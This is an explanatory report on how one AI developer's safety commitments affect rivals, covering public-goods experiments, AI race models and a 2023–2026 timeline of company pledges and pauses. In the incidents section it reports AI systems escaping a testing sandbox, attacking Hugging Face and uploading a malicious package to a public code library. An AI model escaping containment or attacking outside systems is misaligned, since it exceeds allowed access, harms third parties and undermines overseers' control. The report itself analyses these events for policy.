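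A later contributor may also benefit privately from contributing. Vesterlund cites Romano and Yildirim, who show that contributing first can raise the total if the second contributor wants to give more when the first has given more. This can happen when people care enough about the private benefit of their own gift. A developer that sells its products as the safe choice might respond this way, because when a rival adopts a new safety measure, the developer has to do something similar or lose its selling point.

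### When the first contributor knows more

An early contribution can also reveal information. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, considers how a team leader can get rational people to follow her when she knows how much a project will pay off but may exaggerate to make them work harder. If she works hard on the project herself, they have better evidence of its value, because she would be wasting her own effort if it were worthless.

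Vesterlund applies this idea to charities. In her model, two donors don't know whether a charity is valuable or worthless, and the first donor can pay to find out. If she learns that it is valuable, she wants the second donor to know. But an ordinary gift would not convince him, since a donor who had not checked might give the same amount to create the same impression. The informed donor therefore has to give so much that an uninformed one would not want to copy her.

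Suppose each donor has 12 to spend, the charity is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, and finding out which costs almost nothing. Under Vesterlund's formulas, each donor gives 1.33 if neither knows the charity's value. If both know it is valuable, each gives 4, for a total of 8. If only the first donor knows it is valuable, she gives 5.14 to prove it, and the second gives 3.43, a little less than 4 because of crowding out. The total is then 8.57, which is more than when both donors know the charity's value from the start.

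But signalling doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. In Hermalin's model of a team, one member's effort doesn't reduce anyone else's. Vesterlund notes that if one donor's gift can substitute for another's and the first donor can give only once, a charity would often do better to keep the first gift secret.

AI developers have private information, since each can test its unreleased models without the others seeing the results. If A cancels a profitable release after such tests, B has reason to suspect that A found something serious, although the product may just not have worked. A speech about the dangers of AI is weaker evidence because A gives up very little by making one. Signals can also reduce safety efforts. If B believes that A understands the danger well and then sees A do almost nothing, B may conclude that there is little to worry about.

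### When the others care about fairness

People sometimes return a favour even when they gain nothing by it. They may also dislike being better off than somebody who has worked harder. *Endogenous Leadership in Teams* (Huck and Rey-Biel, 2006) finds that leading by example helps the whole team when its members dislike differences in effort.

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) shows how strong this dislike has to be. In its game, a player can either keep 40 pence or make a contribution that pays each of the two players 30 pence. If the leader has contributed, a follower gets 60 pence by contributing too and 70 pence by refusing, which leaves the leader with 30. Refusing gains the follower 10 pence but puts him 40 pence ahead of someone who has helped him. If being 40 pence ahead bothers him at least as much as losing 10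 pence, he will contribute. A leader who knows this will contribute first even if she cares only about money.

When two such players choose at the same time, they both contribute only if both care about fairness and each trusts the other to contribute. When they take turns, it is enough for the follower to care about fairness. A selfish developer therefore has a reason to contribute first if its rival cares about fairness. In Varian's case, by contrast, a selfish developer moves first and contributes nothing.

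### What people did in experiments

Several experiments have tested these predictions with students playing for small sums of money. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, compared three two-person games with similar predicted outcomes. According to Gächter and colleagues, first movers initially tried to exploit their position, but by the end people contributed about as much when they moved in turn as when they moved simultaneously, and the two players shared the cost almost equally. However, the players valued the public good almost equally, so changing the order was predicted to change the total by just one token.

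Gächter and colleagues made the difference between the players larger. They had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play 15 rounds in pairs that were reshuffled after every round. Each player received 17 tokens and could keep them or put them in a shared account that paid both players. The "high" player in each pair earned more from the shared account than the "low" player. In one version of the game, a selfish high player would contribute 15 tokens if alone, and a selfish low player 6.

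| Who moves first | Predicted total | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither (simultaneous) | 15 | 14.3 |
| Low player | 15 | 13.3 |
| High player | 6 | 10.2 |

The total fell when the high player went first, but by less than half as much as Varian's model predicts. High players also earned less when they went first, averaging 1,203 points compared with 1,289 when both players chose simultaneously. They should have earned 1,340 by going first and contributing nothing.

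Free riding failed mainly because many second movers were willing to lose money to punish it. In 49% of the games in which the low player went first, the high player contributed less than was in his own interest. Most punishments followed a first contribution of 0 to 2 tokens. Players punished more and rewarded less as they gained experience.

In the running example, punishment could easily spoil A's plan. Suppose A promises nothing, and B responds by buying 2 units instead of 4. B loses 0.77, but A's gain falls from 8.32 to 4.16. A would have done better to pay for 6 units, for a gain of 4.75. A company may be less willing than an angry student to endanger itself to punish someone, particularly when the public would suffer too. Still, A can't assume that B will pay for whatever is left.

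In a second version of the game, the low player earned even less from the shared account, and the model predicted that the high player would contribute all 15 tokens whoever went first. High players who went first did contribute nearly all of their tokens, and they averaged 1,164 points, compared with 1,321 when they went second. Second movers punished selfish leaders but did little to reward generous ones. A developer that contributes far more than its share should therefore not expect others to reciprocate.

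Potters and colleagues tested whether people follow a leader because of what she knows or because they want to be fair. They had 192 students play 18 rounds of the game. Contributing cost a player 40 pence and paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. At 30 pence, the contributor lost 10 pence and the pair gained 20. In half of the sessions both players knew the amount, and in the other half only the leader did.

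When only the leader knew what a contribution was worth, showing her choice to the follower raised total contributions by about 50%. Followers copied 81% of contributions and 92% of refusals. Leaders seemed to expect this. When a contribution was worth 30 pence to each player, 75% of leaders contributed if the follower could see their choice, compared with 15% if the follower could not.

When both players knew the value, leading had no significant effect on the total. At 30 pence, followers matched a third of the leaders' contributions, which was just enough to cover the average leader's loss. They never contributed when the leader had refused. Since only 27% of leaders contributed, the followers' contribution rate was 9%, compared with 27% when the two chose simultaneously. Some followers did care about fairness, but this helped only when the leader contributed. Potters and colleagues conclude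 that signalling explains most of the benefit of leadership in their game.

In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let some pairs of players vote on whether the informed player should go first. Both had to agree, and 81% of pairs did. Of the followers, 85% copied a leader's contribution, and the pairs that agreed contributed more than twice as much as those that did not. This comparison exaggerates the effect of leading, because the pairs that did not agree may have been less cooperative to begin with. When the experimenters chose the order instead, leading raised contributions by about 50%. The paper shares some of its data with the 2007 paper, so this is not a second confirmation of the 2007 result.

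The uninformed players voted to see the other player's choice 99% of the time, while the informed players, who were the leaders, voted to show theirs 82% of the time. The informed players who sometimes voted against showing their choice had been copied slightly less often in earlier rounds. A developer with bad experiences of leading might likewise stop leading, even if it would still benefit on average.

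Players who can choose their own timing in Varian's game seem to avoid the most harmful order. Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) found that players tended to delay contributing, and that those who valued the public good highly did not rush to commit to a low contribution. This suggests that AI developers may be more likely to wait for one another than to race to commit to doing nothing. Waiting would be a bigger problem with a hazard that grows in the meantime than it is in a game that ends after a few minutes.

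Other experiments have found mixed effects of leadership when everyone knows the stakes. Potters and colleagues cite one by Moxnes and van der Heijden in which players could enrich themselves by harming the group, and they did less harm when a leader went first. This game resembles a shared hazard more closely than a donation game does. But Potters and colleagues also cite a study by Gächter and Renner in which leading did not raise contributions to an ordinary public good.

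Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Vesterlund describes a 20-hour telethon that raised $771 an hour when the hosts read out donors' names and pledges, compared with $412 an hour when local performers appeared and no pledges were announced. The organisers read out more pledges in the last three hours, when people may have been giving more anyway, but announcements still seemed to help when the researchers excluded those hours.

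These experiments do not show how an AI company would respond to a rival. The students in Nottingham were anonymous, rarely met the same partner twice in a row, and earned about £12 each. Developers know who their rivals are and deal with them for years, so they have more opportunity to return a favour or retaliate, though their shareholders may object to either. The experiments are most useful as evidence against assuming either that others will always exploit an early contribution or that they will always follow it.

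### Telling the cases apart

Considering what B would still want to do if A had already finished its part helps predict B's response. In the running example, once A has bought 6 units, a seventh is worth only 0.62 to B, so B buys nothing. In the weakest-link example, B's second, third and fourth units of security are worthless until A has bought its own. Nobody can measure these values precisely for a real company, but B's engineers would probably know whether A's work replaces theirs or makes it more useful.

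| Case | What A might do | How B would probably respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's work replaces B's | Publish a safety method that B can use | Do less research of its own |
| Weakest link | Protect its model from thieves who could rob B instead | Raise its security to A's level, up to a point |
| Fixed cost | Pay a large part of the cost of a testing centre | Pay the rest, if the centre is worth that much to B |
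| Signalling | Cancel a profitable release after private tests | Check its own models for the same danger |
| Fairness | Admit outside evaluators at some cost to itself | Do something similar, and stop if A stops |

The last two cases can look the same from outside, because B follows A in both. A could distinguish them by publishing its test results. If B was following only because of what A seemed to know, it can now judge the danger for itself, and A's sacrifice should matter much less. If B still won't act until A does, it probably cares about fairness or about falling behind. In the experiment with both kinds of information, followers matched most contributions when only the leader knew the value, but only a third when both players knew it was 30 pence.

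B may also adopt a measure soon after A for an unrelated reason, such as a serious accident or a new law that affects both. The best evidence of crowding in would be a case where A changed its policy, little else changed, and B then did something it had previously refused to do. Crowding out is harder to detect because it consists of work that B would have done but didn't. One sign would be an unexplained cut in B's safety research after A publishes its own.

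These distinctions also affect what A should promise. If its work replaces B's, A should not commit to a large amount before B has committed to anything. For a weakest-link measure such as security, A can usually commit first safely if it doesn't go far beyond what B is willing to match. If A is relying on its sacrifice as a signal, the sacrifice has to be large and easy to see, and A should explain what it found.

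Delay doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. If A delays a dangerous model by six months, it reduces the hazard for everybody, which gives B less reason to be careful. B may also take the delay as evidence that the danger is real. Meanwhile, A falls behind, and B has to decide whether to use those months to take the lead. Its choice depends on how close the two are and how much it values winning, which are the main quantities in models of AI races.

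## What one developer's restraint achieves in models of the AI race

Models of AI races add the competition that the example of developers A and B leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Each developer in the model decides only once, so none can slow down and wait to see what the others do.

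Two working papers from late 2026 model what happens when one developer slows down. In Gan's model, the developer's rivals slow only partly, and its restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader can end with both firms keeping to a safe pace.

### A race between three developers

Gan models a race during the "takeoff", the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal developers each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Because compute doubles every six months, a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each stage. Cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 25% therefore lengthens a developer's takeoff only from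 18 months to about 22.

Delay reduces risk in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A one-year delay cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower developer also spends more months running dangerous systems.

Each developer maximises

exp(−(H₁ + H₂ + H₃)/3) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ).

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. H₁ is the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) that the industry would face if all three developers did as much research as the first. H₂ and H₃ are defined the same way for the second and third developers, so each developer controls a third of the total. The second factor is a discount of r = 0.25% for each of the T months before the developer arrives. In the third factor, B is the value of the developer's business whether or not it wins the commercial prize, Π is the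 value of that prize, which is three times B, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. A catastrophe leaves every developer with nothing, whoever causes it.

Arriving early helps a developer win the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.08. A developer that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

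Now suppose one developer considers taking a month longer. Let V be the fall in cumulative hazard if all N developers took the extra month. Acting alone, the developer achieves only V/N. It gives up r through discounting, and a further κ(N − 1)π/N because its chance of winning falls. Here κ is 0.075 and measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, while π is 0.5 and is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The developer stops slowing down when the benefit of another month equals its cost. Multiplying both by N gives

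V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. Under a common rule, everyone slows together, so nobody's chance of winning changes and the developers count the whole reduction in hazard. The condition is then V = r, or 0.25% a month. A racing developer requires 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the three would if they decided together.

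In the model, racing developers put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would still be 47%.

The shared hazard and the competition for the prize make each other worse. If speed no longer affected who won, developers would cut research to 0.33% of compute, and the risk would be 12%. If they still competed but each counted all the hazard its own research added, they would use 3.1% of compute for research, and the risk would be 33%. A developer that counts only a third of that hazard acts as if each month of head start were worth three times as much.

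In Gan's model, adding developers speeds up the race. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

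### When one of the three slows down

To see what one developer can achieve, Gan holds that developer's research share at a low level and lets the other two choose their best response. All three developers start with a research share of 50%, and the risk starts at 75%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one developer restrained | Risk if a common rule sets the same share | Portion of the common rule's reduction |
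| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals also slow down, but this crowding in contributes little. With the rivals still at 50% and the first developer at 0.06%, the formula gives a risk of about 61%. The first developer therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points of risk reduction, by nearly removing its own third of the hazard, and its rivals account for about 4. The rivals are still racing each other, and the V at which they stop slowing falls only from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

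The rivals also get most of the benefit. With these results, the payoff formula shows the restrained developer's expected payoff falling from about 0.48B to 0.38B, because its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, to about 1.02B, because the rival faces less danger and has one fewer competitor. If a common rule held all three developers to 0.06%, each would get about 1.6B.

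A developer gives up much less with partial restraint than with full restraint. If it cuts its research to 5%, it arrives about 14 months after its rivals instead of 49 and keeps roughly a 15% chance of the prize. The risk falls by 10 points, while the developer's expected payoff falls by a few percent. The formula probably understates this loss, because it leaves out customers and investors who might leave a slower company. Even so, a developer that wants to commit early should seriously consider moderate restraint before it considers giving up the race.

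When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But their race also becomes closer to an even two-way contest, where an extra month's head start shifts the odds most, and that is a reason to speed up.

If the developers start level and one slows slightly, its rivals also slow when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two developers, the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so a slight slowdown would leave the rivals' speed unchanged. They slow down in the table only because the restraint there is large. If the prize were twice B, a slight slowdown would make them go faster. Nobody has measured the ratio for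 real AI companies, so a developer cannot use the model to predict how its rivals would respond.

### Sharing safety research instead of delay

Developers could also agree to do more safety research while each company chooses its own speed. Gan requires a higher safety share from all three and compares the outcome when they race with the outcome when a common rule also limits capability research.

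| Safety share for everyone | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk with a common rule on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising safety research fivefold lowers the risk by about 21 points, while the common rule on research lowers it by about 69 points without any extra safety research. Developers undo part of the benefit of safety research by racing faster, because once full speed is less dangerous, a month of delay prevents less harm but lowers a developer's chance at the prize by as much as before. Similarly, if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but racing developers would raise their research share to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

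In the last row of the table, developers use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for capability research, which leaves none for customers. This is a weakness in the model, because it leaves sales out of the developers' payoff. A real company needs the revenue, so it would probably speed up less.

A developer can keep a promise about safety effort while still racing, so the promise does nothing to reduce the fear of falling behind. For this reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord's audits won't slow the race. The AI Futures Project's proposed floors avoid this problem because they also limit capability research, so developers would share the delay as well as the safety work.

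### How much the numbers can bear

The 8.3% figure rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then chooses κ so that the model produces this result. Discounting and the shared hazard account for 0.75% of the 8.3%, and the contest has to account for the rest. The 75% risk is the AI Futures Project's guess.

With a 25% risk at full speed, the racing figure drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race, because developers would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize. The assumption also fails when the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

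The assumption of constant research shares is a more serious limitation for studying the order of commitments, because developers in the model cannot slow down for six months, watch their rivals and then decide whether to continue. The paper is by one economist and has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and reports having checked all of the output.

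The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The finding that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is more robust, because it follows largely from the assumption that each of the three developers creates a third of the hazard.

### When a rival can see the pause and respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can each change their speed at any moment, choosing anything between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), after seeing what the other has done. The safe level of capability rises steadily at a speed g, which is less than 1, and neither firm pays for this progress. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the safe level. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

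Which outcomes are stable depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of danger at which racing from the safe level would cause the same loss as under the changing danger the firms actually face.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcome | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Even together, the firms earn more by racing than by pacing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | Both do better if both pace, but a firm facing a rival that always races should race too |
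| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that always races |

One of the paper's numerical examples shows how a pause can hold in the middle range. In it, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. Firm A is exactly at the safe level and slightly ahead of firm B. If both race, A's future profits are worth 0.345 relative to its initial profit rate. A could instead slow down to the speed at which safety improves and let B catch up. If B then keeps racing and A has to rejoin the race, A's profits are worth 0.340. If B also slows down once it catches up, they are worth 0.370 by the paper's formulas.

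Slowing down thus lowers A's payoff by about 1.5% if B takes advantage of it and raises it by about 7% if B follows. A should slow down if it sees more than about a one-in-six chance that B will follow. B has a good reason to follow, because once the two are level, each gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. B cannot expect to pull ahead while A holds back, because A would start racing again too. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is at or below the upper limit, the threat of racing forever can keep both firms pacing whenever they prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

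Above the upper limit, A does not need to trust B at all, because avoiding the danger for a short time is worth more to A than the part of its lead it loses.

The pause also has to come early enough. Systems already above the safe level stay dangerous during a pause, and the leader has to wait for safety to catch up while its rival closes the gap. If safety is far behind, the leader would lose too much of its lead by waiting, so it keeps racing, even in the equilibrium where firms would otherwise pace. A commitment that would hold now may therefore fail after another year of racing.

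### Why the two models disagree

The effect of one developer's restraint depends most on which systems create the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced system does, so when the leader stops, the hazard stops growing, and the follower adds nothing to it until it overtakes the leader. Gan assumes that each developer's systems add their own share, so two-thirds of the hazard continues however careful one of the three developers is. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits a danger that appears only with new capabilities, while Gan's suits dangers such as theft or loss of control, which a company slightly behind the leader could cause just as easily. Gan's seems closer to the present situation, in which several companies are a few months apart.

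The models also differ in what a developer loses by slowing down. Gan's race has a single prize, and a developer that arrives four years late has almost no chance of winning it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses an advantage but still has half of a profitable market. If AI companies expect one winner to take nearly everything, they will be much less willing to slow down to test whether a rival will follow.

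Developers' ability to respond to each other also matters. A firm that can resume racing risks little by pausing, and its rival knows that cheating will restart the race. Models with fixed research shares exclude such responses. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, which makes both trust and retaliation simple. With three, the frontier keeps moving if any one continues, and the two that paused must decide whether to punish the third by resuming a race that endangers everyone. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain even with two firms.

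The models even differ on the effect of better safety research. In Gan's model, developers respond to it by going faster. In the other, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the safe level can then grow almost as fast as one that races. Sharing safety research therefore raises the safe level for everyone if there is a recognisable one that developers can keep to, but without one, each developer may treat the extra safety as room to accelerate.

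### Promises with penalties

Neither model includes a penalty for breaking a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a simpler race between pairs of developers. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips them risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

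With the paper's main parameter values, a careless developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If the risk of disaster is 60%, two careful developers each earn an average of 51 per round, and two careless ones each earn about 31. When a careless developer faces a careful one, the careless one earns 61 and the careful one earns 0.6. A developer that promises to be careful whatever its rival does could therefore earn almost nothing, even though both would earn more if both were careful than if both were careless.

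Han and colleagues let the two developers sign an agreement before they start. It takes effect only if both sign, and a signatory that then skips the precautions suffers a penalty that slows it down. The most successful strategy at moderate risk is to sign, take precautions with anyone else who signs, and skip them with anyone who refuses. Refusing brings no advantage, because the refuser faces a rival as fast as itself. The penalty eliminates developers that sign and cheat if imposing it slows the punisher only slightly. If it slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results.

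The paper also argues against penalising every unsafe developer. When the risk is below about 33%, the developers as a group earn more by taking it, so blanket penalties suppress useful risk-taking. Voluntary agreements avoid this problem because a developer can openly refuse to sign. But the argument depends on a disaster harming only the developer that took the risk. A 30% chance of a catastrophe that everyone suffers would not be a useful risk, so the case against blanket penalties does not apply to a shared hazard, though a joint agreement would still protect a careful developer.

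These results come from simulated populations of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy has earned most. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, use the same kind of race in networks where some developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. They find that a small number of well-connected developers that always take precautions can spread safe behaviour through most of the network. Others imitate the well-connected developers because they collect earnings from more races.

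That is a much stronger response than Gan finds, but it depends on some developers having more connections than others. The effect is far weaker when every developer competes with every other, and networks lose most of their advantage when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of competitors. The leading AI companies mostly compete directly with one another, and they calculate as well as imitate. A prominent company's example may therefore spread more easily among the many smaller developers than among its closest rivals.

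### First and second developers in one supply chain

Some developers build on each other's work instead of racing. For example, a general-purpose developer might train a language model that a specialist then adapts for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study how to divide safety obligations between the two. In their model, the general-purpose developer invests in performance and safety first, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue.

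In the paper's basic example, the two developers share revenue equally. Each unit of performance or safety brings in 1, and adding an amount x of either costs the developer x². Without regulation, each developer adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.4 units, safety falls, even though the product already exceeded that minimum without regulation.

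| Safety requirement | First developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | First developer's net gain | Specialist's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 for the first developer, 1.0 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The first developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4, so it adds no safety and leaves all of it to the specialist. It loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of adding safety. A has the same temptation to promise nothing in Varian's model, but here the regulator has guaranteed that the specialist will make up the shortfall. In this example, a requirement below 0.375 would change nothing, and one just above 0.5 would raise safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist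 lowers safety whenever costs have this general form and both developers would have invested in both safety and performance without it.

Requirements on both developers can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each wants the other to invest more in safety, but neither can rely on an unenforceable agreement, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. Binding requirements on both prevent this. The model leaves out rival supply chains and catastrophe, so it cannot predict how fast competing AI companies will move. It gives regulators a reason, however, to set the first developer's obligation before the specialist's or at the same time. If a weak obligation for the specialist comes first, the first developer learns how much safety work it can leave undone.

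## Whether companies followed one another, 2023 to 2026

Theoretical models cannot show how a real developer will respond to a rival's promise. AI companies have made many promises since 2023, some of them soon after a similar promise by another company. The later company may have been following the earlier one, or both may have been responding to the same summit, incident or government request. Nobody can observe what the later company would have done if the earlier one had made no promise, so the evidence consists of the promises' dates and wording, and what each company was already doing.

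| Announced | First promise | Later promise | Gap | Later promise compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House's voluntary commitments | Eight more on 12 September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | 53 days; a year | Equal |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a frontier safety policy | OpenAI on 18 December 2023, Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, Meta on 3 February 2025 | 3, 8 and 16 months | OpenAI's about equal, Google DeepMind's more tentative, Meta's narrower |
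| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | Four more afterwards | Varies | Equal |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI discloses a pause in some training | Anthropic discloses one on 31 August | 13 days | Hard to compare |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic pledges embedded evaluators | OpenAI promises the same | Same day | Equal in words, weaker in the terms OpenAI later set |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | Anthropic discloses a delay in pretraining on 30 November | About two months | Narrower, but with no incident behind it |
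| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | None known | | |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic discloses that delay of at least six weeks | OpenAI proposes shared limits | Same day | Weaker, since OpenAI announced no new delay |

### Promises that governments asked for

In July 2023, the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to accept eight voluntary commitments. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. Apple joined in July 2024, six weeks after presenting its first large set of generative AI features.

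The companies were responding to the same government, so their signatures are poor evidence that they were following each other. Apple's timing suggests that it signed because it had entered the market, and Google's signature a year earlier probably had little influence on that decision. Signing also required little of the companies. Where the promise dealt with particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already released, so no company had to change a product it was selling.

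Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. Such a policy lists the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will need before it continues training or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published 90 days later, had much the same structure. OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing a model if that risk stayed above "high". Google DeepMind's policy named capability levels to watch for but left much of the response to be decided when a model approached one. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

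The companies had a common source for their policies, so the similar structure may not come from imitation alone. ARC Evals, now called METR, had been promoting policies of this kind and advised Anthropic on its policy. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in October that it was writing one.

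The summits seem to explain the dates of the later policies better than Anthropic's example does. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies by the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the eight days ending on 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, and xAI published a draft the same month. Meta could have copied Anthropic's policy at any time in the previous 16 months, so it seems to have acted because of the deadline.

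Anthropic's example may still have mattered indirectly, because an early committer can influence its rivals by giving governments a text to copy. The companies in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back any model they could not keep below them, which resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI had already put in writing.

Companies have also weakened their promises one after another. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Both companies were reacting to competition, so these changes are no better evidence of imitation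 than the original promises were.

The Next Web points out that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown within months of weakening its pledge. An analysis from Fudan University describes Anthropic's proposed pause as conditional, because laboratories in several countries would have had to stop together and submit to checks.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

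Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic may have paused before it disclosed doing so, so the order of the announcements does not establish which company paused first.

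Each company had also had an incident involving its own models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). A company whose model has just attacked outsiders has good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do, because it has to find out what went wrong and will look reckless if the same thing happens again.

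The incidents were already public, so Anthropic did not need OpenAI's pause to learn that agents could escape. Rivals can learn something from a cancelled release when only the developer has seen the test results.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

The clearest case of one company following another began on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) mentions offices, access badges and company laptops in connection with this access. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" the same day and promised that OpenAI would also adopt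 it.

Altman was interested in slowing down without prompting from Amodei. A day earlier, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had used an all-staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause with rival companies. The two men were also under similar pressure, as the Hugging Face attack was in the news and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity. Both men wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", which echoes the title of the AI employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

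Altman seems to have taken the idea of embedded evaluators from Amodei but to have reached the general aim independently. The measure was unusual enough that his promising it too is reasonable evidence of imitation, and no summit deadline explains why he would do so on that day.

The recruits in Amodei's Race to the Top would need weeks or months to influence a rival, so they don't explain such a quick response. But Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. They are a more plausible explanation here, because Altman would have found it awkward to refuse outside scrutiny so soon after his company's agents had attacked somebody else.

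A promise on social media is easy to make, so the terms that followed are better evidence of how far OpenAI was willing to go. Anthropic again moved first. On 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team with employee-like access. Six METR employees have tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

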